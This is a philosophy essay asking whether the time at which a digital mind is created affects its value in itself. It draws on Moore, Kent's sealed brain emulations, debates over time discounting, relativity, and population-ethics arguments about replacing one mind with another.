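# Does the timing of creating digital minds affect their value in itself?

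## The question and the terms it needs

Whether the timing of a digital mind's creation affects its value in itself is a question in value theory, the branch of philosophy about what is good and how good it is. A digital mind is a computer-based system with mental states that would make it matter morally for its own sake. Suppose an engineer can start such a system in either 2030 or 2130. Either way, it will have forty years of mostly happy experience, with the same thoughts and feelings in the same order, and then end. The question is whether starting it on one date would be better in itself than starting it on the other.

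The question is whether the date of creating digital minds matters if the same minds would exist at either date, with the same lives, and nobody else would gain or lose. These conditions exclude most of the reasons that come to mind for preferring one date, because those reasons concern something other than the date itself. Electricity may be cheaper in 2130. Laws may by then protect digital minds from abuse, which would make a mind's life better as well as later. An early start might comfort a lonely owner, or take up hardware that would have run another mind, so that different minds live, or fewer.

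Philosophers define "digital mind" differently. Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a broad definition in *Introduction to Meditations on Digital Minds*, which includes AI systems that merit moral consideration merely because there is good enough evidence that they matter. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, he uses "AI moral patient" for a system that does in fact matter, whatever the evidence. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin use a narrower definition in *Digital Minds*. They require that the individual be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that individual, and that its mental life arise from computing hardware rather than a living brain. The choice of definition matters little for the question of timing, which concerns minds whose lives have some value and can be discussed without settling whether any computer today has such a mind.

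For human beings the question stays mostly hypothetical, because a couple who wait a year to conceive will almost certainly have a different child. Software is easier to move. An owner can store a program unrun for a century, or halt it midway, save its state and resume from the same point. Copying costs so little that Mogensen and colleagues think a very rapid population explosion could follow if people have incentives to build conscious systems. And a deterministic program that receives the same inputs goes through the same steps every time, so a run in 2130 can match a run in 2030 exactly. (All this assumes that the right computation is enough for a mind, which some theories of consciousness deny.)

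### Two meanings of "in itself"

Value in itself is the value a life has apart from its effects on anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the contrast with a series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and its value does not derive from the value of anything else. If the engineer's program comforts a lonely owner, that comfort is an effect of the program and not part of its value in itself.

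"In itself" has two meanings, and the answer about dates depends heavily on which one is meant. The stricter meaning comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), he calls a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and in what degree, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He drew two consequences. The same thing cannot have the value in different degrees at different times or in different circumstances, and anything exactly like that thing must have the value in the same degree. Two separate things can be exactly alike even if their surroundings differ. For example, a patch of colour with a red ring around it may be exactly like a patch without one. Moore meant the "must" to hold even in a universe with different causal laws, but he admitted that he could not say precisely what sort of necessity this was.

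The date of a run of the program is a relation between that run and other events. A run in 2030 takes place so many years after the first computer and so many years before whatever comes later. The date is external to the life, as the red ring is external to the patch. So if the run in 2130 is exactly like the run in 2030 in everything internal to it, the two lives have the same intrinsic value by definition. This may well seem too quick, because the definition settles a question that ought to be settled by an argument about dates.

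Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, a claim he called the principle of organic unities. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a thing's own intrinsic value stays constant, but its contribution to the wholes that contain it can vary. For example, two tunes may each be pleasant alone but make a cacophony when played together. So a follower of Moore can accept that the program's life has the same intrinsic value at either date and still believe that history as a whole goes better if that life occurs in 2030.

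The looser meaning of "in itself" is value for its own sake. Christine Korsgaard separated this meaning from Moore's in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). She argued that philosophers often conflate two contrasts, one between ends and means, and the other between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. Once these contrasts are separated, a thing can be valuable as an end because of its relations to other things. Her examples include gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which people prize for their own sakes but only on condition that they are useful. In *Rethinking intrinsic value*, Kagan (1998) also urged philosophers to leave open the possibility that intrinsic value rests partly on relations, and gave the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen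 (1999) add the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They argue that her admirers give the dress an independent value because it was hers, beyond any use it has in bringing them nearer to her.

If a dress can have this kind of value because of its connection to a person, a life could in principle have some because of when it was created. On this meaning the question is open, but that is far from showing that dates do add value. The examples all involve a connection to something that stands out, such as Lincoln or Diana, and a year alone is not much like that. The first digital mind might have this kind of value, but it would come from being first rather than from the date, since a mind started in 2130 would also be first if nobody had run one earlier.

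Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report a more general doubt from Michael Zimmerman, who asked why rarity should make a stamp valuable for its own sake when other relations, such as its usefulness for communication, do not. They call the worry fair and answer that only a substantive theory of value, not a definition, could settle it. Anyone who thinks that an early date adds value needs the same kind of theory.

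Thomas Hurka describes the choice between definitions more abstractly in *Value Theory* (2014). On a strict account, a state's intrinsic goodness depends only on properties that involve no relation to other states, and the test is whether a universe containing that state alone would be good. On a less strict account, a state's intrinsic goodness is the portion of the world's goodness located in it or attributable to it, and that portion may depend on anything. The definition given above, value apart from effects, is closer to the less strict account because it excludes consequences but allows relations to other states.

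Moore's defenders answer the examples of the dress and the pen with what Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call the reduction manoeuvre. They say the value belongs to the state of affairs that a dress with this history exists. The tie to Diana is then part of what has value, so the value is intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the order of explanation backwards, because the state of affairs has value, if it does, only because the dress does.

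Suppose the bearer of value is the state of affairs that this life takes place in 2030. The year is then internal to that state, so the corresponding state for 2130 is not exactly like it, and Moore's definition no longer implies that the two have equal value. The quick answer therefore holds only if value belongs to lives and not to dated states of affairs. Philosophers also disagree about what bears intrinsic value. W. D. Ross ascribed it to facts, Roderick Chisholm to states of affairs, and others to concrete things such as lives.

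### Moving one life and moving all of them

There are two ways to make the program's life start later. A single-life shift moves one life earlier or later and leaves everything else in place. A whole-history shift moves every life by the same interval. In a very short example history, Anna is born in 2000, the digital mind starts in 2030 and Ben is born in 2060. Each row below gives the starting dates after a shift of a hundred years.

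| | 2000 | 2030 | 2060 | 2100 | 2130 | 2160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-life shift | Anna | – | Ben | – | digital mind | – |
| Whole-history shift | – | – | – | Anna | digital mind | Ben |

The mind starts in 2130 in both rows. In the upper row, though, it has moved from before Ben to after him, and it no longer shares any years with Anna. The lower row preserves the order of the lives and every gap between them. Someone who cares about order, or about who lives alongside whom, can object to the upper row and have no complaint about the lower. Someone who cares about the calendar year itself can object to both. (The years in the lower row come from a clock that does not move along with the events, and philosophers dispute whether the idea of such a clock makes sense.)

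Time-shift invariance is the claim that a shift of this kind leaves value unchanged, and its strength depends on whether the shift moves a single life or the whole history. Suppose that moving any single life, with its welfare held fixed, never changes the value of the outcome. Then one can move Anna by a century, then the mind, then Ben, and reach the lower row without changing the value at any step. For a finite number of lives, invariance under single-life shifts therefore implies invariance under whole-history shifts. The reverse does not follow, because a person can think the lower row is equally good and still care about the order of lives. The step-by-step argument also doesn't work for infinitely many lives, because the steps never end. The clearest case for single-life invariance uses a digital life sealed off from the rest of the world, since only such a life can be moved without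 changing anything else.

A change of date must also leave the length and speed of the life unchanged. Computers in 2130 may be so much faster that they run the forty years in an afternoon. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) examines a thought experiment that bears on whether this speed matters to the mind. A woman called Simone has tiny probes in her nervous system that record all her neural activity from birth. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, once in under an hour and once over decades. If the simulation is conscious at all, every run feels the same from the inside. Many people infer that, as far as feelings go, every run is equally good for the one who lives it, so felt time matters and clock time does not.

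Mogensen rejects the inference. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and compares it with a mind that feels the same pain for two. He pairs each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one. Neither mind could tell at any of these moments which experience it was having, yet the longer pain is surely worse. So two experiences can match moment for moment from the inside and still differ in welfare. He admits that he cannot rule out a better theory of felt time, but he thinks the burden of proof now falls on those who measure welfare by felt time.

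Whoever is right, the disagreement is about how long a life takes, not when it happens. Moore allowed that a difference in size may be a difference in intrinsic nature, and duration seems to be the same sort of property, while position in time does not. A fair comparison of a digital mind run in 2030 with one run in 2130 therefore uses the same clock speed for both. It also has to distinguish storage before a life starts from a pause in the middle. A century in storage before the start contains no experience and changes only the date of the life, whereas a century's pause halfway through leaves half of the life in one period and half in another.

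### From one life to the value of an outcome

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Population ethics offers competing rules for deriving the value of an outcome from the welfare of individuals, when the number of individuals can differ between outcomes. Here, w₁, w₂, …, wₙ stand for the lifetime welfare of each of the n individuals who ever live.

- On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it: w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
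- On the average view it is welfare per head, the same sum divided by n. Some versions take one average over all time, and others take an average for each period.
- On a critical-level view, a new life adds value only by the amount its lifetime welfare exceeds a set level c, so the value is (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).
- On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for someone.

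If Anna and Ben each have 50 units of welfare and the digital mind has 80, the total is 180, the average over all time is 60, and the value with a critical level of 20 is 120. These figures stay the same if the mind's start moves from 2030 to 2130, because no date appears in the formulas. Averages taken period by period can change, since the mind counts towards the average of whichever period it lives in. On a person-affecting view, the later start is worse only if it is worse for someone. Anna and Ben are unaffected, so it would have to be worse for the mind.

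Whether the outcome with the earlier start is better is a separate question from whether the earlier start is better for the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a villain called John, whose health is good for him, though someone might still deny that it is a good thing that he is healthy. A third question is whether we have more reason to bring the earlier start about. Under the simplest form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences, the right act is the one whose consequences are intrinsically best, so our reasons follow the value of the outcomes. Other theories allow for other reasons, so if the engineer has promised her backers a start in 2030, she has a reason to keep to it even if the two dates are equally good. A planner with a pure time preference, who gives a later benefit less weight only because it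 is later, will also choose 2030, but her choice doesn't show whether she believes the later life is worth less or merely cares less about it.

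## A sealed digital life, run now or a century later

In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent describes digital lives that are sealed off from the rest of the world. He imagines several 21-year-olds who are terminally ill today. Their disease has ravaged their bodies but left their brains intact, and there is just time to scan the brains before they die. Software can then emulate every relevant detail of how each brain works, so that each person's life continues on a computer from the age of 21. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that the emulations are conscious and that each is the same person as the patient. The technology does not exist, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds in general as still largely hypothetical.

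The emulated people live inside an isolated computer. Nobody outside observes them, and they have no effect on the rest of the world, so the only possible reason to run the emulations is that the lives are good in themselves. A solitary life might be miserable, so the computer simulates surroundings in which each person seems to meet many others. Everything inside is deterministic. If an emulated person does an experiment with a random outcome, the outcome comes from a list of random numbers that the programmers drew up beforehand and use in every run.

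Kent allows four choices, where N is any number of lives:

| | In parallel, on different computers | In series, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| The same life | Alice's life, N times at once | Alice's life, N times in a row |
| Different lives | N people (Alice, Bob and others) at once | N people in a row |

All the candidates are equally admirable and would have equally good lives. Kent is torn over whether repeating Alice's life is worth as much as running different lives, but we can set that aside by comparing only the two options with different people. If Alice and Bob each get forty years of emulated life, both lives start in 2030 in parallel, while in series Alice's starts in 2030 and Bob's in 2070. Alice's life is the same either way, so choosing the series only moves one life, Bob's, forty years later.

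### Risk, affinity and Kent's verdict

Kent considers two reasons for preferring earlier lives. The first is the risk that later lives never happen, since a catastrophe could destroy the technology before a long series ends. He rules out this risk by assuming that every emulation will certainly finish. The second is affinity, since people may expect to share more memories and attitudes with their contemporaries than with their descendants. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a similar thought may justify caring less about one's own distant future. But Alice and Bob are our contemporaries, and Bob's emulation begins with the same memories and attitudes whether it starts now or in the distant future. Because it never interacts with the outside world, it also continues in the same way.

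With both reasons gone, Kent says it is "hard to find any justification for preferring either" order. The total value is the same, and he cannot see why it should matter whether that value arises within one lifetime or over N lifetimes in a row. He has looked for a reason and not found one, but he has not shown that none exists.

Of the reasons to run a digital mind sooner, risk is the easiest to mistake for a reason about the date itself. Suppose a stored program would produce a life with 80 units of welfare whenever it runs, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that something destroys it first. The chance that it survives a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. Multiplying 80 units by that chance gives an expected value of about 72.4 units, compared with 80 for a run that is certain to start today.

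A planner who has to choose now therefore has a good reason to start now. But the missing 7.6 units come from the risk of losing the program in storage. With perfectly safe storage, the 2130 run would have an expected value of 80 units. If today's launch had a 9.5% chance of failing, today's run would have an expected value of 72.4. If the program survives the century, the life it produces has the full 80 units.

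A constant yearly risk is calculated the same way as a constant yearly discount on welfare, so people confuse the two. But real risks need not be constant. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this point about public policy in *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007). He argues that time and risk are only imperfectly correlated, and that beyond some horizon the risk may hardly grow as more time passes. If the stored program is in danger for only ten years, its expected value falls to about 79.2 units and stays there, however long the wait.

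The effect is large for Kent's long series. A hundred lives of forty years each, run one after another, take 4,000 years. If a civilisation-ending catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year, the hundredth life has only about a 2% chance of starting, and on average about 25 of the hundred would start. If the lives run in parallel, all hundred start at once. Anyone who feels that the parallel option is obviously better may be responding to this risk, even after Kent has asked them to ignore it.

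### The argument in steps

Kent does not number the steps of his reasoning, but for one sealed life that could start in 2030 or 2130 it comes to something like this:

1. Same contents: both runs contain the same experiences, in the same order and at the same speed.
2. Same welfare: if the contents are the same, the life goes equally well for the one who lives it.
3. No outside effects: neither run makes anyone else better or worse off.
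4. No remaining difference that matters: nothing else that differs between the two outcomes affects their value.
5. So the two outcomes are equally good.

Whether the two runs can have the same contents depends partly on engineering. A program that can read the date may behave differently in 2130. *Emulation-Completeness of Programming Languages* (2026), which examines how faithfully one program can run inside another, gives the example of a program that consults Coordinated Universal Time and so can compare its own progress with time outside. However, engineers can sometimes offset a program's internal clocks. For the sealed life, they would have to cut off every outside clock and supply a simulated one with the same starting time in both runs. Tasks that run side by side could also make the runs differ, because the order in which they finish can depend on the machine. The paper proposes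 simulating the scheduling of the tasks and keeping them synchronised.

Kent admits that consciousness may depend on what a computer is made of as well as on what it computes. If so, running the same computation on the hardware of 2130 might produce a different mind or none at all. The comparison therefore needs the same kind of hardware at both dates.

The later run also needs to go at the same speed as the earlier one. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes, standard models of digital computation measure time in steps, regardless of how long each one takes. The paper cites O'Ritchie and Klein for another view, modelled on real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the computation itself. If they are right, a life run at half speed might not contain the same experiences. But waiting a century to start doesn't change the intervals between steps, so even on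 their view the two runs can match.

### Beliefs and achievements

A hedonist can easily infer that two lives with the same contents have the same welfare, because she thinks that a life goes well or badly only through how it feels. On other theories, it also matters whether a person's beliefs are true, her achievements real and her desires satisfied. Kent anticipates one such objection, that a life so deceived about its true situation has no value. He replies that one could instead emulate a large community of people who interact with one another, over many generations if need be. Their friendships would then be real.

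That deals with deception about company but not with mistakes about the outside world, which can depend on the date. Suppose Alice believes that her sister is alive. The belief is true, perhaps for most of the forty years, if the run starts in 2030, but false throughout if it starts in 2130. Or suppose Alice proves a theorem during her emulated life, and somebody outside proves it in 2090. She is the first to prove it in the earlier run, but in the later run she is repeating old work without knowing it. If true beliefs and original discoveries make a life better for the person living it, the earlier run is better for Alice, although the two feel exactly alike.

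Kent's own example is especially open to this objection. He makes the patients our contemporaries to remove affinity as a reason, but people who have lived in our world for 21 years bring many beliefs about it with them.

An engineer could avoid most of these problems by creating a community with no beliefs about anything outside it. Its calendar would count from its own first year, and its members' beliefs about their surroundings would be just as true or false whether it ran now or a century later. Mathematics is harder to seal off, because people outside can prove the same theorems. For timing not to matter there, originality within the community would have to be the kind that counts, which is plausible but not obvious.

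There is a better reply, I think it fair to say on the invariantist's behalf, in what actually makes the difference in these examples.

Alice's loss from a later start comes from her sister's death and the rival's proof, not from the year. If medicine kept the sister alive until 2200 and nobody else proved the theorem, Alice would lose nothing on either count by starting in 2130. A later start can also help: if she believes that doctors have found a cure for her disease, her belief may be false in 2030 and true in 2130. If all of history were shifted in time, the sister and the rival would move with Alice, so nothing would change.

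The objection still has some force, because cutting a life off from all outside causes does not guarantee that its welfare stays the same when it is run at a different time. On theories that tie welfare to the outside world, we have to assume separately that the welfare stays the same.

The same gap affects the claim that nobody else gains or loses. Kent stipulates that the emulations have no effect on the outside world, which rules out competition for electricity and hardware. But suppose Alice's mother wants Alice to be alive while she herself is old. Only the 2030 run satisfies that desire, even if the mother never learns of either run. Some philosophers think that satisfying a desire can benefit a person who never finds out about it. On their view, the choice of date can affect the mother's welfare despite the seal, so the example needs the further condition that nobody outside has such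 desires.

### Whether the date itself can matter

The strongest objection is that the fourth step begs the question. A defender of pure time preference can accept that the two runs match in contents, welfare and effects, and still say that the later one adds less value because of its date.

Some well-known statements against her view do little more than deny it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view (Quotewise reproduces the passage in modernised wording). Cowen and Parfit say, in a passage that Cowen repeats, that future costs and benefits will be no less real when they come, but someone who discounts later welfare can agree that it will be real.

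Cowen's remarks about impatience are more useful because he challenges a motive for preferring an earlier date. A hungry man may want his steak now, but great-great-grandchildren who do not yet exist are not waiting to be born, and medieval peasants gained nothing from having been born before us. A program in storage is not waiting either, so if an earlier date appeals because waiting is unpleasant, that reason does not apply to a mind that has not started.

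Another argument, from the debate on discounting that Greaves (2017) surveys in *Discounting for Public Policy*, relies on the Pareto principle rather than assuming that dates are irrelevant. Suppose Sarah could live now, with 80 units of welfare, or a century from now, with 81, and everyone else would be equally well off either way. According to the Pareto principle, an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better, so it is better if Sarah lives later. But a planner who discounts welfare at 1% a year counts the 81 as about 30, and ranks the later life far below the earlier one.

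The sealed digital life is the limiting case, in which the same individual is equally well off at either date. A companion principle is that two outcomes are equally good if the same people exist in both and each is equally well off in both. This principle supports the fourth step without mentioning time. A defender of time preference can reject the principle, but she then has to say that one outcome is worse than another even though it contains all the same people and is worse for none of them. She can instead say that a later date makes a life worse for the person who lives it, but that is a claim about welfare, so she would be denying the second step. Both replies are coherent, but they need more support than the feeling that sooner is better.

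Two recent philosophical defences of time preference concern what people ought to do, not how good outcomes are, so they do not provide that support. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives, and compares this with special obligations to family and friends. A mother may have a stronger duty to save her own child than a stranger's, even if her child's survival is not a better outcome. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, likewise appeals to agent-relative reasons, which depend on the agent's relation to those affected. Lloyd and Mogensen could both be right about our reasons even if the two runs of the program are equally good.

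Lloyd uses this distinction to answer a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64% of people said that a death from pollution next year and one a hundred years from now were equally bad. He replies that this is a judgement about badness and does not affect his claim about duties. But the fourth step is about badness, so the survey mildly supports it. The support is not stronger because a large minority disagreed and the question was not about sealed lives.

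Moore's principle of organic unities gives a different reason to resist the fourth step, since history as a whole might be better with the sealed life at one point than at another. Kent has some sympathy for such judgements, since he thinks a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. Someone might also prefer a history in which happiness rises over time, or in which minds of a new kind appear while their inventors are still alive. Sealing the life does not remove this objection, because lives can form a pattern without any contact between them. But these patterns depend on the order and spacing of lives, not on the year.

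### What relativity adds

In a footnote, Kent asks whether the timing of two emulated lives could still seem important to someone who thinks in terms of relativity. In relativity, no signal travels faster than light, and an event's future light cone is the region of space and time that light, or anything slower, could reach from it. All observers agree that an event inside the cone comes later (the two events are timelike separated). If neither event lies in the other's cone (they are spacelike separated), observers who move differently can disagree about which came first. Kent asks whether it can really matter if one life lies just outside or just inside another's future light cone.

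This is a strong point against anyone who thinks simultaneous and successive lives differ sharply in value. The difference would have to appear when a life crosses a boundary, even though nothing in the life changes there. The point is weaker against a gradual discount. A defender of time preference could measure the gap between two events by proper time, the time shown by a clock that travels steadily from one to the other. If the events are *t* years apart and *d* light-years apart, the proper time is √(*t*² − *d*²). This falls to zero at the edge of the light cone, so the discount would not jump there.

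Under this measure, a life that starts a hundred years from now on a planet 99 light-years away would count as only about 14 years later than the present, while one that starts on Earth at the same time would count as a hundred years later. It is hard to believe that distance could offset delay in this way.

Relativity changes much less for the engineer with one computer. The start in 2130 lies inside the future light cone of the start in 2030, so all observers agree on the order and disagree only about the length of the gap. A clock beside the computer would show a hundred years, while an observer passing at 60% of the speed of light would measure 125. Observers could disagree about the order only if the later run took place more than a hundred light-years away.

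Cowen imagines a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light, whose crew can return to Earth millions of years from now having hardly aged. A planner who discounts welfare by Earth's calendar would have almost no reason to give them enough fuel to land. Cowen thinks this is plainly wrong, and asks how the astronauts differ from anyone else who will live in the distant future. A sealed computer on a slower ship raises the same difficulty. At 99% of the speed of light, forty years of experience on board take about 284 years by clocks on Earth, and a planner who discounts has to decide whether to use the ship's clock or Earth's.

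If she chooses the clock on board, the astronauts get their fuel. Lloyd mentions the objection from relativity in a footnote and defers it, but part of his account already fits the physics. He defines an agent's "region of moral concern" as the part of spacetime she can causally influence from where she is, and all observers agree on where that region lies. So relativity rules out the simplest version of time preference, in which a single universal calendar fixes how much later one life is than another, but it does not refute time preference altogether.

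## One mind now or a different mind later

In Kent's example, the same person lives on either date. Real choices will seldom be like that, because postponing a project by a century will probably mean running a different mind. Suppose a machine has just enough running time left for one digital mind to live for fifty years. Its owner can run mind A from 2030, or leave the machine off for a century and run a different mind, B, from 2130. Each would have 50 units of welfare, one for each year, and neither would affect the outside world.

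According to the replacement argument, the two options are equally good:

1. A's life from 2130 would be as good as A's life from 2030.
2. B's life from 2130 would be as good as A's life from 2130.
3. So B's life from 2130 would be as good as A's life from 2030.

Step 1 is time-shift invariance for a single life, which the sealed example supports. Step 2 relies on impartiality between persons, the principle that replacing one individual with another who has the same lifetime welfare leaves an outcome equally good. The conclusion follows by transitivity: if one outcome is as good as a second, and the second is as good as a third, the first is as good as the third. The outcome in which A runs in 2130 only has to be possible for us to compare the other two with it, even if the owner could not bring it about.

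Someone who thinks that A now is better than B later has to reject one of these principles, and only invariance concerns time. If she would still prefer A to B when both would start in 2130, her preference for A doesn't depend on the date. The owner may well feel this way if she spent years designing A, but a stranger doesn't have that reason to prefer it.

Step 2 holds on the total, average and critical-level views, because their formulas include levels of welfare but not whose welfare it is. On these views, if B would have 51 units, then B later is better than A now, and the owner who cares only about the value of the outcome should wait.

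### Why delay usually changes who exists

Parfit made the link between timing and identity famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a person's identity plausibly depends on the particular egg and sperm she came from, so even a split second's delay in conception would very probably produce someone else. By altering when people conceive, a policy can change which children are born to everyone whose life it affects. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

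Stored software could in principle produce the same mind after a delay, but a developer who waits a century is unlikely to use the old program. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that an operator can immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a copy of the newest edition, and that economic pressure could make this very common. They add that it may be unclear whether a near-exact copy is a new person or the old one running again. There is much less doubt that a mind with a new design and new memories is a new person, and most long delays would produce such a mind.

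When the lives differ in quality, this raises the non-identity problem, in which a choice can seem clearly worse although it is worse for nobody. Suppose that A, if started in 2030, would have only 20 units, because no law yet protects digital minds, while B would have 50 in 2130. Starting A seems the worse choice, but it isn't bad for A, whose life is worth having and who would otherwise never live. It isn't bad for B either, because B never exists if the owner runs A.

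Parfit's own response supports step 2. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women, so that a thousand children who would have had a certain handicap are born without it. The other would test women before conception and advise some of them to wait two months, so that a thousand different children are born, without the handicap. Only the first programme benefits particular children. Parfit thought the two were equally worthwhile, and many readers agree. If they are right, replacing some individuals with others doesn't change how good the result is, at least when the number of individuals and their welfare stay the same.

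### Tie or no comparison

On a person-affecting view, one future is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If the owner runs B, A never exists, and failing to create A wrongs nobody. B has no complaint either. If the owner runs A, the same is true with the names reversed. So neither future is worse than the other.

So either the futures are equally good, or there is no fact about how they compare, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they are equally good, the person-affecting view reaches the same conclusion as the replacement argument for a different reason. If there is no fact about how they compare, that conclusion is false, and so is step 2, because A in 2130 and B in 2130 are also different people.

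The philosopher John Broome found a difficulty that helps to decide between these. It concerns the intuition, which Broome and Morton discuss in *The Value of a Person*, that adding a person to the world is not valuable in itself, even if she would have a good life. Suppose adding her is "neutral" in the sense that the world with her is exactly as good as the world without her. Then running B with 50 units is as good as leaving the machine off for ever, and so is running B with 40. By transitivity, the two are equally good. But running B with 50 units is better for B and worse for nobody, so it is better than running B with 40.

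The same contradiction rules out the person-affecting tie. If creating A now ties with creating B later at 50 units, and also with creating B later at 40, then B's two possible lives tie with each other. A defender of the view therefore has to say that A and B are not comparable, even when A would have 20 units and B 50, so she still faces the non-identity problem.

Philosophers have tried to save the intuition that adding people is neutral in at least two ways. Broome (2000), in *Cost‐benefit analysis and population*, concludes that there can be only one neutral level of lifetime well-being, and that adding anyone below it is bad. This level might be so vague that, over a wide range, adding a person is neither determinately good nor determinately bad. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), replies that the intuition can survive if we interpret it correctly.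 One such interpretation appears in critical-range views. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* defines these as views on which adding a life within a certain range of welfare makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, so that neither is better and they are not equally good.

On at least one version of the view, running A now and running B later are still comparable. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 60 units. To compare two outcomes, we subtract each level *c* in the range from the value of every life. We call one outcome at least as good as another only if it does at least as well for every *c*. Running B gives 50 − *c*, which is positive for some levels and negative for others, so it is incommensurable with leaving the machine off. Running A also gives 50 − *c*, so A and B are equal at every level. If B would have 51 units,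 running B does better at every level. Someone can therefore think that there is no need to run any mind on the machine and still accept the replacement argument about which mind to run.

Shulman and Bostrom reject strict person-affecting views because such views would leave us with no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the climate example refutes the claim that "an act is good only if it makes somebody better off", but not the separate claim that "making happy people is neutral".

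But incommensurability creates a problem. Suppose that running B would also lower the welfare of Ben, who exists anyway, by 5 units. The sum is now 45 − *c*, which is still positive for some levels and negative for others. So on this view the result is not worse, even though Ben is worse off and the only other change is an addition that was supposed to be neutral. Broome thinks that this vague sort of neutrality has incredible implications for cost-benefit analysis. Other theories have problems too. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, reports a series of proofs that no theory can satisfy all the conditions that people find compelling, so choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

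### When A is already running

So far the owner has chosen before either mind exists. Now suppose she started A in 2030 and the year is 2050. The machine has thirty years left. She can let A live out its life, or end it and use the remaining time for B. Each mind has one unit of welfare a year. The last row of the table shows a more extreme case, in which each mind gets a single year.

| | Total view | Critical level of 10 |
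|---|---|---|
| A for 50 years | 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| A for 20 years, then B for 30 | 20 + 30 = 50 | (20 − 10) + (30 − 10) = 30 |
| Fifty minds for one year each | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 × (1 − 10) = −450 |

On the total view, all three are equally good. If B takes over, A loses thirty good years and B gains thirty. Many people find this equal ranking hard to accept. A critical-level view favours letting A finish, because it subtracts 10 units for each life and the second history contains two lives. An average view also favours A, because dividing the same welfare among more individuals lowers the average. On a person-affecting view, ending A's life is worse for A, and B's existence does not make up for that.

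The critical level may give the right answer here for the wrong reason. It deducts 10 for each life, whether or not anyone interrupts that life. If the owner replaces A after one second, the total is still about 30, because A's life adds almost nothing and subtracts 10. If she replaces A one second before the start, the total is 40. The full deduction therefore applies as soon as A begins, when A has hardly had a life, and it doesn't grow as A forms plans and friendships. It can also be outweighed. If B would have more than 40 units in the remaining thirty years, about 1.33 a year, replacing A is better on this view too.

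Shulman and Bostrom suggest other reasons to object to rapid turnover. Digital minds might be psychologically mature and capable of very long lives, yet be replaced after a short time because newer ones are more productive. Dying young may be a large deprivation for such a mind, or unfair to it when others live long. Death may also be bad in itself, apart from the loss of further life. If each death subtracted 10 units, the sums would be the same as in the right-hand column, since each life ends once.

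### Singer on replaceability

The best-known discussion of replacement concerns farm animals. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer considered a farmer who painlessly kills a contented hen and raises another, equally contented, that would not otherwise have existed. If the side effects are the same, the hens' total welfare does not fall. Singer accepted that beings who are conscious but not self-aware are replaceable in this sense. He excluded self-aware beings, who know they exist over time and want to go on living. Killing one frustrates that desire, and creating someone else does not satisfy it.

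On Singer's account, the owner can make up for ending A's life by starting B if A lives entirely from moment to moment, but not if A has plans for the next thirty years. The exemption does not cover A while A is still a stored program, because a program that has never run has no desires to frustrate.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences ought to treat self-aware beings as replaceable too. B will also want to go on living, and if the owner lets B do so, one satisfied preference takes the place of another. Singer replied in a later edition that a preference is like a debt. Creating a new preference and satisfying it only clears the debt, so it cannot cancel the harm of leaving an old one unsatisfied. This is a reason not to replace A, but it also seems to imply that creating anyone makes things worse, since every life leaves some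 preferences unsatisfied and satisfying the rest adds nothing to make up for them.

Others object that the exemption is too narrow, because a hen that dies loses the rest of a good life even if it has no idea that more is to come. Digital minds also raise a problem that hens do not. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could give them preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there are at least fourteen stars. A designer who wanted replaceable minds could presumably leave out the desire to continue living. It would be strange if losing thirty good years mattered less because a designer had arranged for A not to mind.

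### Claims that begin with existence

Another way to protect A is to give special weight to everyone who exists when we choose. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject a strict rule that only existing people count, but that a milder rule giving existing people some extra weight may have wider appeal.

On such a view, starting a mind before a decision gives it claims that it would otherwise lack. Suppose that A would have 1 unit of welfare a year and B would have 1.5, and that the welfare of existing beings counts double. If A is running in 2050, its remaining thirty years count as 60 and thirty years for B count as 45, so A should continue. If A is still in storage in 2050, neither mind gets the extra weight, so the thirty years count as 30 for A and 45 for B, and B should have the machine. An owner who wants A to have those years can therefore change the verdict by starting A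 early.

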